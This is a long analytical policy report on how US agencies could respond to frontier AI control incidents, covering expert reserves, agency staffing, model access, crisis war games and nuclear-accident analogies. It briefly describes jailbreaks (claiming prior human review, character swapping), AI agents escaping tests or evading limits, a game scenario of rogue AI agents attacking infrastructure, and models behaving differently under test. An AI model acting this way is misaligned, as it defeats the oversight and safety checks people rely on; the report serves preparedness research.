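LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a National AI Reserve Corps. A government office would recruit specialists, obtain their clearances and train them with federal agencies, perhaps twice a year. They would keep their normal jobs until the office called them up in a crisis. They would then serve as "special government employees", a status for people who work up to 130 days a year and face somewhat looser conflict-of-interest rules than regular employees.

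Which agency hosts the programme would affect who joins it. The Department of Homeland Security has the most experience of emergencies, but several researchers at leading AI companies told LawAI that they would be less likely to work for a programme it sponsored. NIST, which houses CAISI, understands the technology but has little experience of emergencies.

LawAI designed the reserve corps to bring experts in within days or weeks, but the Fable 5 order came about a day after officials heard Amazon's warning. The corps would have removed the months of hiring and vetting. Someone would still have had to choose whom to call, check their financial interests and get them to a room where they could discuss classified information, all of which is slow. Agencies can also take weeks or months to accept a clearance that another agency granted, so if the corps belonged to NIST, a reservist with the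 right clearance could still be kept out of a meeting at NSA.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reserve has 100 members and 20 of them can test a model's hacking skills. Eight of the 20 work for the company concerned, one of its investors or a competitor, which leaves 12. Six of those answer within two hours, and three of the six are near a secure room. Those three experts would still be very useful to the government, because any of them could ask whether anyone had tried the same prompts on other models. But they could run that comparison themselves only if somebody had already arranged access to the models.

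In the Fable 5 case, staff from Anthropic, its investor Amazon, and competitors such as OpenAI and Google would have been easy to accuse of bias. A reserve of experts meant to help on the first day of an incident therefore needs plenty of people from universities, nonprofits and research centres, even though most of the talent works at the companies.

### The Strategic Reserve and the fellowships

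The government adopted a similar idea seven months later. The June 2026 memorandum NSPM-11 calls for an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of "top non-governmental experts", in the words of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The reserve will draw on private-sector specialists as needed, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The federal Office of Personnel Management is responsible for creating it. Small Wars Journal (2026) called the concept "novel and untested" and expected trouble with clearances, intellectual property and private-sector pay.

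Horizon launched its AI Rapid Response Fellowship in the same month. The programme places experienced technical and policy specialists in federal offices faster than usual, starting as soon as possible rather than when an incident occurs. This could make them more useful than reservists on the first day of an incident, because they would already have badges, computer accounts and colleagues who know them. New federal staff normally wait a few weeks just for building passes and equipment.

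The personnel agency also runs Tech Force, which began in 2025 and places technologists in temporary federal jobs. The June executive order directed the agency to use Tech Force to hire more cybersecurity staff, so the program may add more to the government's cyber skills than to its AI skills.

Agencies also have to keep the people they hire. The Department of Homeland Security recruited about 50 people for an AI Corps in 2024, but some have since resigned or accepted the Trump administration's offer of paid departure.

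### Staff and funding at the main agencies

The clearest figures are for CAISI. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, puts the centre's funding for the 2025 fiscal year at $10 million, or 0.00014% of the federal budget. Congress had not agreed on funding for 2026 by then. The president had asked to cut NIST's budget by almost a third, while the Senate had proposed a small increase that included $6 million for CAISI. Egan and colleagues called for $59.2 million a year for the centre, almost six times its 2025 funding.

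These figures predate Mythos, the June executive order and the centre's renaming as CAISSI, so its size may have changed. With 20 staff, the centre would have struggled to work around the clock. The team covered biology as well as machine learning and cybersecurity. If eight of them could test a model for hacking skills, three shifts a day would have left an average of fewer than three people on each.

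The NSA keeps its staffing numbers secret, and LawAI found it difficult to estimate how many AI specialists the agency has. The agency's AI unit, which was called the AI Security Center in June, belongs to a larger centre that works with defence contractors and other companies on cybersecurity. NSPM-11 gave the unit many new jobs, including joint red-teaming with AI companies, helping them vet staff and making their data centres more secure. With so much other work, even a large unit might have few people to spare when an incident begins.

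By June 2026, CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year, according to Horizon, and was on its third acting director. In November, President Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the head of security at the software company Palantir, to lead it. The staff losses matter because in an AI incident CISA would have to warn hospitals, power companies and other possible victims, which takes people who know those organisations.

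Britain started with more money: in 2023 its government announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became UK AISI. That sum was meant to last more than a year, so it can't be compared directly with CAISI's annual budget. UK AISI's speed in stopping its own hacking test in July 2026 is a better sign of its capacity.

### Which models the agencies can test

CAISI has better access to models than one would expect from its budget. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). That month Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had recently renegotiated their existing agreements. Developers sometimes provide versions with weaker safeguards so that testers can see what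 the models can do.

In the centre's work with Anthropic, for example, testers got past a model's safeguards by claiming that a person had already reviewed the request, or by swapping characters in the text. Anthropic then fixed both problems. But the total of 40 assessments doesn't indicate how thorough they were or how quickly staff could do one in an emergency.

Testers also need the right version of a model. One with its safeguards removed is useful for measuring ability, but testers checking a jailbreak need the version the public uses. The dispute over Fable 5 called for both versions. An agreement to test models before release may not cover a research prototype like the one that did most of the damage to Hugging Face. All these agreements are voluntary, and SecureWorld points out that CAISI has no permanent legal standing.

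NSA wants more access than it has. On 27 August 2026 its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency was seeking "access to all the models", as reported by Bennet (2026), in *Tim Kosiba*. He did not name the companies involved or confirm that any of them had given NSA an unreleased model. The agency was not starting from nothing, since it had already been using Mythos 5. Bennet lists three forms that access could take, and they would be useful for different things in an incident:

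- NSA could use a service that the company hosts. Analysts would get the current version, but the company could switch it off and might see what they were testing.
- NSA could run the model on government-controlled machines. Analysts could then work in private at any hour, though their copy might be out of date.
- NSA could use a model to test the security of classified networks. This would show how dangerous the model is to those networks, but not whether the public version's safeguards work.

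The agency's relations with the companies became strained in December. Reuters reported on 6 December that NSA was considering new rules for AI research on cryptography, the mathematics behind secret codes. The rules would require researchers doing sensitive work to have government clearances, and might give NSA the first look at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters also reported that AI labs had paused such research under pressure from the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by Axios, likened the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

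Two days later NSA replied that it was "not slowing down advances in technology" and was working with the companies to protect their technology and staff from foreign spies, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) noted that the agency did not say whether it had asked anyone to pause or narrow their research. Both accounts could be true, because an agency can protect a company from spies while pressing it to drop one line of work.

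The dispute could both help and hurt incident response. A first-look rule would give NSA early warning of code-breaking results, though it would not help with agents that escape from tests. But if researchers expect that telling NSA about a surprising result will stop their project, they may wait until they are certain before calling, leaving officials less time to respond.

### What the companies cannot learn from officials

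Egan and colleagues argue that the companies lack both the national security expertise and the commercial incentive to manage these risks. One of LawAI's scenarios shows how good engineers could miss a serious problem. A company's model combines public information about satellites and works out where US intelligence coverage has gaps. The company's testers see the answers but release the model because they don't realise that the answers are secret, and only someone who already knew the secret could have recognised the danger.

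Nobody outside the AI companies seems to know how many of their staff hold security clearances. LawAI found that the companies are reluctant to describe their in-house expertise, and the government has no complete list of its own. Small Wars Journal describes an arrangement between the NSA and Anthropic in which cleared AI specialists help test and secure models for national security work, so at least a few staff hold clearances.

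A few cleared engineers may not be enough. If one in ten of a company's engineers held a clearance, an on-call team of five would include at least one cleared person only about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). That person also couldn't share what they learned with the rest of the team. For example, the NSA might know that a foreign intelligence service is using certain servers while an AI company is trying to work out who gave its agent an order. If the one cleared engineer isn't reading the logs, someone has to find a way to tell the person who is which addresses to look for without explaining why.

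The clearances that NSA is considering for cryptography research could help by letting more lab staff receive classified information. But they would also bar many foreign researchers from the work, and the newly cleared staff would be cryptographers, who may know little about their company's test environments.

Officials may also hold back information that isn't secret in itself, for example because it would reveal that they are about to act. After the Fable 5 order, Anthropic complained of a similar lack of detail.

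### Whether the shortage is really of AI skill

One reply to LawAI is that the agencies are already very good at the work most incidents involve. Horizon says NSA has one of the deepest benches of technical cyber talent in government, and LawAI notes that many people regard it as one of the world's most powerful cyber actors. Most of the serious incidents of 2026 involved stolen passwords, software flaws and intrusions, which NSA and FBI investigators have handled for decades. On this view, the government needs to add a few AI specialists to strong teams rather than create a new corps.

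This is partly right, but the two groups have to be able to work together. LawAI's interviewees stressed that people with deep knowledge of both AI and another field are extremely rare, and one said the cyber agencies have an acute shortage of people who can manage projects combining AI and cybersecurity. Specialists from different fields usually take longer to develop a shared technical language than a crisis lasts.

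Another reply is that the government has enough experts for the first day but doesn't listen to them. CAISI's staff were apparently not on the June calls about Fable 5, which fits this view. The executive order signed earlier that month gave NIST only a consulting role, which surprised some observers, according to Horizon.

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost his job as the centre's director after four days because White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic. He had moved across the country to take the post and had given up his Anthropic shares, which is what conflict-of-interest rules usually require. Other researchers who are considering a government job or a place in the Strategic Reserve probably know what happened to him.

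Which shortage matters more depends on the incident. Comparing Fable 5 with other models would have taken only two or three testers. CAISI had that many, so the bigger problem in June was probably including them in the discussions. The number of analysts matters more when there is a lot of evidence to read. At 200 entries an hour, one analyst would need 85 hours to check Hugging Face's log of 17,000 actions, and three analysts sharing the work would need about 28 hours. Hugging Face took hours because it used an AI model, so an agency with few analysts but a suitable model could outperform a larger agency without one.

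### What headcounts and interviews leave out

A headcount doesn't show who is on call outside office hours, which models they can use or whether a senior official would speak to them. When CISA lost a third of its staff, it could have lost most of its AI knowledge or very little, depending on who left. Skilled staff can also make poor judgments, as UK AISI's own incident in July showed.

The interviews have other weaknesses. LawAI often attributes a view to "one interviewee" or "multiple interviewees", so readers can't tell how common it is. Officials who want more staff have a reason to stress the shortage, as does Horizon, which places specialists in government. The interviews also took place before the incidents of 2026, and at that point nobody had seen these agencies handle a fast-moving dispute over a frontier model.

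Response time would measure an agency's readiness more directly than its number of specialists. Someone could phone the agency's duty officer without warning on a weekend, describe a suspected jailbreak and measure the time until a qualified person runs the first test on the right version of the model. If an agency with 15 specialists took two hours and one with 40 took nine, the agency with fewer specialists would be better prepared for the first day of an incident.

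## What crisis exercises and two nuclear accidents show

Nearly all the published exercises put less pressure on officials than a surprise phone call at the weekend would. In a tabletop exercise, people play their roles in an invented crisis and talk through what they would do. Accidents in older industries tested officials harder, and in some of them officials depended on a company's account of a technology they barely knew. Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011 are especially useful examples because official inquiries later reconstructed who knew what, and when.

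### An attack of unknown origin

RAND's "Infinite Potential" games deal with crises on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Girven, a member of the RAND team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that the total has since reached the hundreds.

The Robot Insurgency game comes closest to a control incident. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four two-hour runs of the game, held over two months from spring 2025. The players played senior members of the National Security Council, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

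In the first turn, the players learn that a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks are under way abroad, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through networks worldwide, and are taking over factories.

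In every run, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter a Chinese move against Taiwan. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they suspected a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government can't easily mobilise against China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess in the first turn could have ruined the response in the second.

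The players therefore wanted a way to find out quickly who or what had launched the attack, and whether it was deliberate. Many doubted that the government could do this without help from AI companies. The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. In a real incident, officials could begin with steps like these before they know the cause.

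Shutting down the machines at risk proved harder to plan. Players didn't know which machines were vulnerable, whether a selective shutdown was possible or how to arrange one with the companies that owned them. Lacking a better list, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's critical infrastructure sectors, which are too broad for deciding what to unplug first. In the second turn they discussed counterattacks ranging from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In one run, players pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telecommunications network as well, which might prevent officials from even phoning the developer.

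The four groups were quite different. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth run had worked in government, but 11 of the 12 players in the third were analysts, nine of them junior. Smith and colleagues mostly pool the results, so readers can't tell whether experienced officials behaved differently from junior analysts.

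### Deciding whether to believe a company

Another RAND game, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), starts with a $200 billion Chinese programme to reach AGI within a year. An American company then announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for government support. The players had to decide whether to believe the company's technical claim, and they disagreed about what AGI was and what advantage it would give. Those who thought reaching AGI first would be decisive wanted to bypass the government's normal procedures.

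The company in this game had an incentive to exaggerate, while a developer reporting an incident has reason to play down the danger. In both cases, officials need someone outside the company who can check its claims.

The European exercises that RAND ran with UK AISI and Mila, a Canadian research institute, added a conflict of interest for the government. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government had funded and publicly backed the developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake. The players could not assess the model independently, so they relied on the developer's account of its risks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the players lost their leverage over FlowGPT's developer.

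The European officials found specific, practical advice to the organisations most at risk more useful than a broad public warning or silence. They also suggested using public funding and procurement contracts to get more information from developers. A government would have to write disclosure requirements into the contract beforehand, while the developer still wants the money.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated biological crisis. Players gave the highest priority to disease surveillance and early warning, and disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on people trying to misuse them.

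| Game | Runs and players | Crisis | What players lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 runs, 50 players | Deadly cyberattack of unknown origin, later traced to AI agents | A quick way to identify the attacker; a plan for selective shutdowns |
| Two Moonshots | 6 runs, designed for 10–16 players each | Chinese AGI programme; US company says it has reached AGI | A way to check technical claims |
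| Viral Uplift | 10 runs, 119 players | Pandemic after the accidental release of an AI-generated virus; others race to acquire similar weapons | Disease surveillance and early warning |
| European exercises | 3 runs, 15–20 senior officials each, in Germany, the Netherlands and France | Criminals exploit a state-backed model, then an open-weight rival appears | Agreed thresholds; independent testing of the model |

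### Rehearsals by governments and companies

CISA ran the first US government exercise on AI incidents in June 2024. More than 50 experts from governments and companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, spent four hours on a simulated attack. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), the exercise helped CISA learn whom to contact in the private sector. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* records a second exercise with industry and foreign partners. In January 2025, the agency published a playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents.

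These exercises prepared people to protect AI systems from intruders, but in 2026 they had to respond to a model that was itself the intruder. The first exercise's definition of an incident, quoted by SecurityWeek, covered events that endanger an AI system, other systems it enables or creates, or the information they hold. A French exercise at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 also involved an attack on an AI system. In the organisers' briefing, ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025), attackers break into an AI supplier's systems and poison a model's training data to target an airport.

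At a Washington workshop in April 2025, participants worked through crisis scenarios that included ambiguous intelligence about a loss of control at a frontier AI company, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025). In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, spent a day that spring on AI security scenarios with the think tank CIGI. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* calls the findings preliminary. In a July 2026 war game, members of the US Congress weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure, according to DiMolfetta's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026). The attackers in that game were people with a known motive, so the lawmakers did not face the question that most troubled RAND's players.

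The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, works with federal officials, congressional staff, state agencies and their European counterparts to stress-test how existing AI laws would function in a national security crisis. Its public description doesn't name the participants or describe the scenarios or results, so the tests are evidence of interest in the problem but not yet of how officials perform.

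The organisation has published more about a discussion it held in London in December 2025 with 36 experts from 12 countries, including staff of frontier AI companies and government testing institutes. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) reports that the capacity to respond "exists on paper only", and that investigators often can't tell which AI system was involved, how someone had modified it or where else it might be running. The participants did not all agree on these points, which came from their experience and opinions rather than a rehearsal.

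AI companies also hold exercises. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises and said it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. By Curi's account, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to influence the laws that would follow. This is useful preparation for hearings, but it wouldn't help an official who calls a company in the first hour of an incident to ask whether a model is still running.

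### The limits of a game

Crisis exercises don't show how likely their scenarios are. RAND's players faced a rogue AI in every run of Robot Insurgency because the designers had written one into the scenario. Lawson (2026) makes this point in *The Day After 2*, objecting that journalists take the companies' rehearsals as evidence of the threat. He also thinks that warnings of cyber catastrophe have followed the same pattern for thirty years.

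The designers' choices also influence what players seem to discover. All four groups in Robot Insurgency concluded that they urgently needed to know who was responsible, but the designers had withheld that information. If they had named the attacker at the start and hidden the number of infected machines, the players would probably have asked for a better way to count them.

Four runs of one scenario can't support much of a conclusion about behaviour. If only half of all such groups would make a particular choice, there would still be about a 6% chance that all four made it (0.5⁴). We would learn more if the designers varied the facts from group to group. Smith and colleagues suggest that some players in future runs could be able to identify the attacker quickly. Suppose RAND put an independent tester on the call in ten randomly chosen games and left the tester out of ten others. If eight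 of the first ten groups waited for a test before acting and only three of the others did, that would be fair evidence that having a tester available changes decisions.

RAND's games also give players help that real officials may not have. A specialist briefs each group at the start of a turn and answers questions, and the players can trust the answers because the specialist has no stake in the outcome. Public accounts of the calls about Fable 5 mention no such specialist. Real officials may therefore have more trouble with technical evidence than the games suggest.

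The players don't face real consequences either. Someone who recommends shutting down driverless cars across the country doesn't have to answer to a hospital whose supplies didn't arrive. This could make players bolder than real officials, but it could also make them more patient, since nobody will die while they ask another question. Exercises are therefore a poor guide to how often officials would order a halt.

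Another weakness of these exercises is that they can produce wish lists. RAND's note-takers record the capabilities that players ask for or seem to need, but players don't have to choose between, for example, a new analysis team and backup communications. The host's own views can also influence the conclusions. *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* reports that the head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, called the discussions a "wake-up call" after an exercise with emergency-call and other public safety officials. That description may be accurate, but it reflects a view the group already held.

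Exercises are most convincing when they reveal a practical gap. If a group of former officials can't work out which company to phone during a simulated crisis, the shortage of contacts is real.

### Three Mile Island: what the control room knew

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" partly from the accident at Three Mile Island. He argued that in a complex system whose parts affect one another quickly, small faults can combine before anyone understands them. A RAND essay about advanced AI opens with his remark on adding "complexity and coupling to catastrophe".

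At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps failed at the plant's second reactor, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. They also misread the water level and cut back the emergency cooling. Roughly half the core melted, although nobody knew this for years.

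President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. Its report, *The Need for Change* (1979), describes a response dominated by "almost total confusion". The operating company, Metropolitan Edison, gave the state reassuring accounts on the first morning. That afternoon the lieutenant governor told reporters that the situation was "more complex than the company first led us to believe". The company's staff had misjudged the accident themselves before they misinformed others, much as OpenAI's staff misjudged their early alerts in 2026.

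Like the light on the control panel, an engineer's report that an AI agent has stopped may mean only that the shutdown command was sent. An official should ask how anyone knows that the command worked.

### The evacuation that officials advised and withdrew

On Friday morning, staff at the headquarters of the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimated that people near the plant might receive 1,200 millirems of radiation an hour from a possible release. Moments later, someone passed on a measurement from the plant of exactly 1,200. It seemed to confirm the estimate, and an NRC official phoned the state to recommend evacuating everyone within ten miles.

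The match was a coincidence. A helicopter crew had taken the measurement directly above the plant's ventilation stack, where the radiation was far stronger than on the ground outside. Asking where the reading came from would have exposed the mistake. The state's own radiation experts doubted that an evacuation made sense, but jammed phone lines made it hard to check.

Governor Richard Thornburgh called the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, who withdrew the recommendation. Hendrie was not much better informed. In a recorded meeting that morning, he compared himself and the governor to "a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions". Thornburgh first advised people within ten miles to stay indoors. He later asked whether pregnant women and small children should leave, and Hendrie replied that he would get his own wife out if she were pregnant, because nobody knew what would happen.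 Hendrie gave no probability, but Thornburgh could act on his answer. Soon after noon, Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave.

That advice applied to a few thousand people. A survey for the NRC later estimated that about 144,000 people living within 15 miles had left. Many were responding to several days of contradictory statements as well as to the governor's advice. Local plans covered only a five-mile radius, and over the weekend officials had to improvise plans for a 20-mile radius, which contained about 650,000 people, 13 hospitals and a prison.

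### The hydrogen bubble and Harold Denton

Hot metal in the damaged core had reacted with steam to produce hydrogen, and some of it had collected in a bubble at the top of the reactor vessel. At first, engineers worried that the bubble would block the flow of cooling water. By Saturday, NRC officials feared that it might explode and break the vessel open.

Hydrogen can't burn without oxygen, so the danger depended on whether oxygen was building up in the bubble. Radiation splits water into hydrogen and oxygen. Roger Mattson, a senior NRC engineer, asked outside specialists how fast this was happening, and their estimates suggested that the mixture could become flammable within days. But the estimates left out the reverse reaction. Under high pressure, with so much hydrogen dissolved in the water, any free oxygen would quickly recombine with the hydrogen. Operators of this type of reactor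 routinely add hydrogen to the cooling water for this purpose.

Victor Stello, an NRC engineer at the site, was convinced that Mattson's group had made a mistake. He and Mattson were still arguing on Sunday when President Carter landed at a nearby airport to visit the plant and heard that the regulator's experts disagreed. By late that afternoon, further checks had shown that Stello was right. The Kemeny Commission criticised the NRC for making no effort to tell the public about the error, which left many people still believing that the reactor had nearly exploded.

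Counting the experts on each side would not have helped Carter, because several estimates agreed as a result of the same omission. An official facing a similar dispute about an AI model could ask each side to name its most important assumption, then find someone to check it. In Carter's case, the assumption was about whether the oxygen would survive in the water, which reactor chemists could answer.

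Carter had already improved the response on Friday by sending Harold Denton, who ran the NRC's reactor office, to the site with a team of specialists. Denton could see the data, question the operators and talk to Governor Thornburgh in person. He also became the main public source on the reactor's condition, while Thornburgh's office made the statements about evacuation. On Saturday evening, the Associated Press reported, citing an unnamed NRC official, that the bubble might explode within days. Denton appeared with Thornburgh late that night and told reporters there was no immediate danger.

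The Commission's account suggests that Denton reduced the confusion, but the reactor was also becoming more stable during those days, so the calmer mood was not entirely due to him. A single spokesman can also hide a real disagreement, but Denton told President Carter about both views of the bubble when he briefed him. It probably helped that Denton was a regulator with no share in the company and that his own experts were with him.

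### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of its reactors melted down. The operator, TEPCO, had the available data, but many of its instruments had failed. According to the Japanese parliament's independent inquiry, chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa (2012), Prime Minister Naoto Kan's office could not get useful information from TEPCO or the regulator. Kan flew to the plant the next morning to find out for himself. The inquiry criticised his office for contacting the site directly, because this disrupted the chain of command and took time from people trying to control the reactors.

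Kan also received bad advice. Haruki Madarame, who chaired the government's Nuclear Safety Commission, told him on the morning of 12 March that there would be no hydrogen explosion. Madarame was thinking of the containment vessel, which operators fill with nitrogen to keep oxygen out. But hydrogen leaked from the vessel into the surrounding building, which exploded that afternoon. Like the American experts who had feared an impossible explosion, Madarame was right about part of the system but drew the wrong conclusion about whether an explosion would happen.

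Three days later, ministers understood from calls by TEPCO's president that the company wanted to withdraw all its workers from the plant. Kan went to TEPCO's headquarters and set up a joint response office, which finally put officials and the company's managers in the same building. The parliamentary inquiry later concluded that TEPCO had planned to keep essential staff at the plant, and blamed the misunderstanding largely on the company president's vague wording.

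Japan and the United States gave different evacuation advice. Japan evacuated people within 20 kilometres and told those between 20 and 30 kilometres to stay indoors. On 16 March the NRC advised Americans to stay 50 miles (about 80 kilometres) away, a circle with 16 times the area of the Japanese evacuation zone. The NRC had little data and used pessimistic assumptions. Its chairman told Congress that day that a pool of used fuel had lost its water, which later turned out to be wrong.

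A larger evacuation zone would have carried its own risks. The parliamentary inquiry found that about 60 patients from hospitals and care homes had died by the end of March in connection with the evacuation, and a larger zone would have meant moving many more such patients. The NRC could choose a wide circle partly because most of the resulting harm (C in the rule for deciding whether to halt) would have fallen on Japan if its government had copied the advice.

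The official inquiries disagreed about whether better information would have helped. Japan had a computer system, SPEEDI, that predicted where radioactive material would drift, but its results did not reach decision-makers in time. The government's investigation committee, chaired by Yotaro Hatamura, thought the predictions could have helped residents choose safer directions to flee. The parliamentary commission thought they were too unreliable to decide the first evacuation zones. Both views are reasonable, because choosing an escape route can require less accuracy than setting an evacuation zone.

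### How far the comparison with AI goes

The two accidents most resemble AI incidents in that companies controlled the information. Metropolitan Edison and TEPCO had the instruments and employed the people who could read them, as AI companies control their logs and models. Officials also had little time. Thornburgh's advice to pregnant women came about three hours after the NRC's evacuation call on Friday, and the Fable 5 order came about a day after Amazon's warning. The accidents were also rare enough that the people in charge had no comparable experience, and most officials who handle a serious AI control incident will probably be handling their first.

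Reactor physics, however, was well understood. Specialists already knew the answer to the hydrogen question, and the NRC's problem was finding the right ones and believing them. If an AI agent starts to evade its limits, even the people who trained it may not know why. The hydrogen dispute, in which one of two engineers turned out to be right by Sunday afternoon, may therefore be too optimistic a model for an AI incident.

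Experiments are much easier with AI than with nuclear reactors. Engineers could not look inside the damaged core at Three Mile Island until 1982, and they could hardly repeat the accident in another reactor. Testers with access to an AI model can run it hundreds of times in an afternoon, although the model, unlike the hydrogen in a reactor, may behave differently when it is being tested.

In 1979 there was also a regulator with legal powers. The NRC had licensed the reactor, had inspectors inside the plant within hours of the first alarm, and could order the company to act. No US agency has comparable authority over frontier models. Still, the NRC's powers did not prevent the mistaken evacuation call, which was made because a radiation reading taken from a helicopter reached an office in Maryland without its context.

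The biggest difference is that a reactor stays in one place. Thornburgh could draw a circle on a map, and people outside it were safer than people inside. An AI company's customers may be in a hundred countries, and an escaped agent or a copy of the model's weights could be on servers that even the developer can't locate.

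## Who should advise and who should be able to order a halt

At Three Mile Island, it was clear that the governor would decide whether to evacuate and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would advise him, although some of its advice was wrong. The United States has not settled who should fill either role for frontier AI. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Fable 5 offline, possibly without asking its own testing centre. Researchers and officials have proposed giving the leading role to the security agencies, a civilian testing institute, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) or the AI companies.

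### Four candidates for the lead

The argument for the security agencies is that they have classified information and can act quickly. Senator Mark Warner, who wants the NSA to test the most powerful models before release, said the Hugging Face breach showed the need for "secure testing with government agencies engaged", according to Reuters. NSA staff can use classified benchmarks and look for foreign involvement in an incident without waiting for security clearances.

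*After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino's playbook from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, proposes making the Office of the Director of National Intelligence the "federal fusion point" for information about AI risks. The office would combine intelligence about foreign threats with what CAISI learns from companies and outside testers, then warn CISA and other agencies that defend networks. It would also define measurable signs that AI is approaching a dangerous capability, and tie them to responses chosen in advance, such as tighter export controls. If an incident crossed a set level of severity, a new council called REACT would quickly convene experts from a reserve corps to assess the threat and the response plans. The playbook does not give the council power to halt a model.

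The government moved partway towards this design in October, when the Director of National Intelligence became chair of the Super Intelligence Force. One drawback is that outsiders cannot check a judgment based on classified evidence. NSA is also a customer of the AI companies and was using Mythos 5 when the Commerce Department restricted the model, so its staff could have their own reasons to want a model kept running.

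Egan and colleagues proposed in November 2025 that CAISI should lead federal agencies' work on AI risks. A separate working group, run by the White House science office and the National Security Council, would coordinate policy, plan for crises and report regularly to Congress. They argue that a government with well-practised procedures is less likely to panic after a setback, and they fear a serious accident could hold back AI as Three Mile Island held back nuclear power.

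A civilian institute can also publish its methods, so a company or UK AISI could repeat a test and find a mistake in it. But an institute needs independence and access to test models well. The White House removed one of the centre's directors after four days, which is a poor sign for its independence. Rosen and Covino point out that the centre's testing agreements appear to cover only models that companies intend to release, and they want new agreements for models used internally. They propose giving the centre at least $84 million a year, compared with the $59.2 million that Egan and colleagues requested.

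CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, thinks DHS is "naturally positioned" to lead preparations for AI emergencies. The department already prepares for other disasters and works with the agencies responsible for each critical infrastructure sector. This would help if an AI failure spread, for example, from a bank's payment system to the shops and hospitals that rely on it. CSET suggests that CAISI or Commerce's export-control bureau could receive sensitive reports from companies and pass them to DHS. It acknowledged that DHS needed more AI expertise even before CISA, a DHS agency, lost about a third of its staff.

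Another disadvantage of handing AI emergencies to an agency that runs cyber emergencies is that some of them don't involve a cyber incident. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, by Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors, explains that Australia's crisis framework names a leader and a plan for each type of hazard but has no entry for AI, and that the closest entry is for cyber incidents. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, however, it has not compromised any computer system. Under the cyber plan, officials would start with the wrong minister in charge and the wrong experts advising.

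Grundy and Sadler want a separate plan that sets out who can authorise each response, such as restricting access to a model, returning to an earlier version or asking data centres to cut off its computing power. AI companies and data-centre operators would meet Australia's crisis officials before an emergency. The plan would also include contacts abroad, especially in the United States, because the model and its developer may both be outside Australia. Being able to reach the right person in Washington or San Francisco might be an Australian official's most useful power in a crisis.

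The Trump administration has so far left most decisions with the companies. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that under the June executive order, developers choose whether to submit models for review and can work with agencies to select "trusted partners" for early access. Joseph Alm, an assistant secretary at DHS, defended this approach at the Black Hat security conference in August. According to Cybersecurity Dive, he said that frequent conversations with AI executives will do more than regulation to prevent security crises, because even the smartest people don't know where the technology is going. He added that the government had many tools for stopping a lab that went too far but would not name them, which makes it hard for companies to know what would lead the government to intervene.

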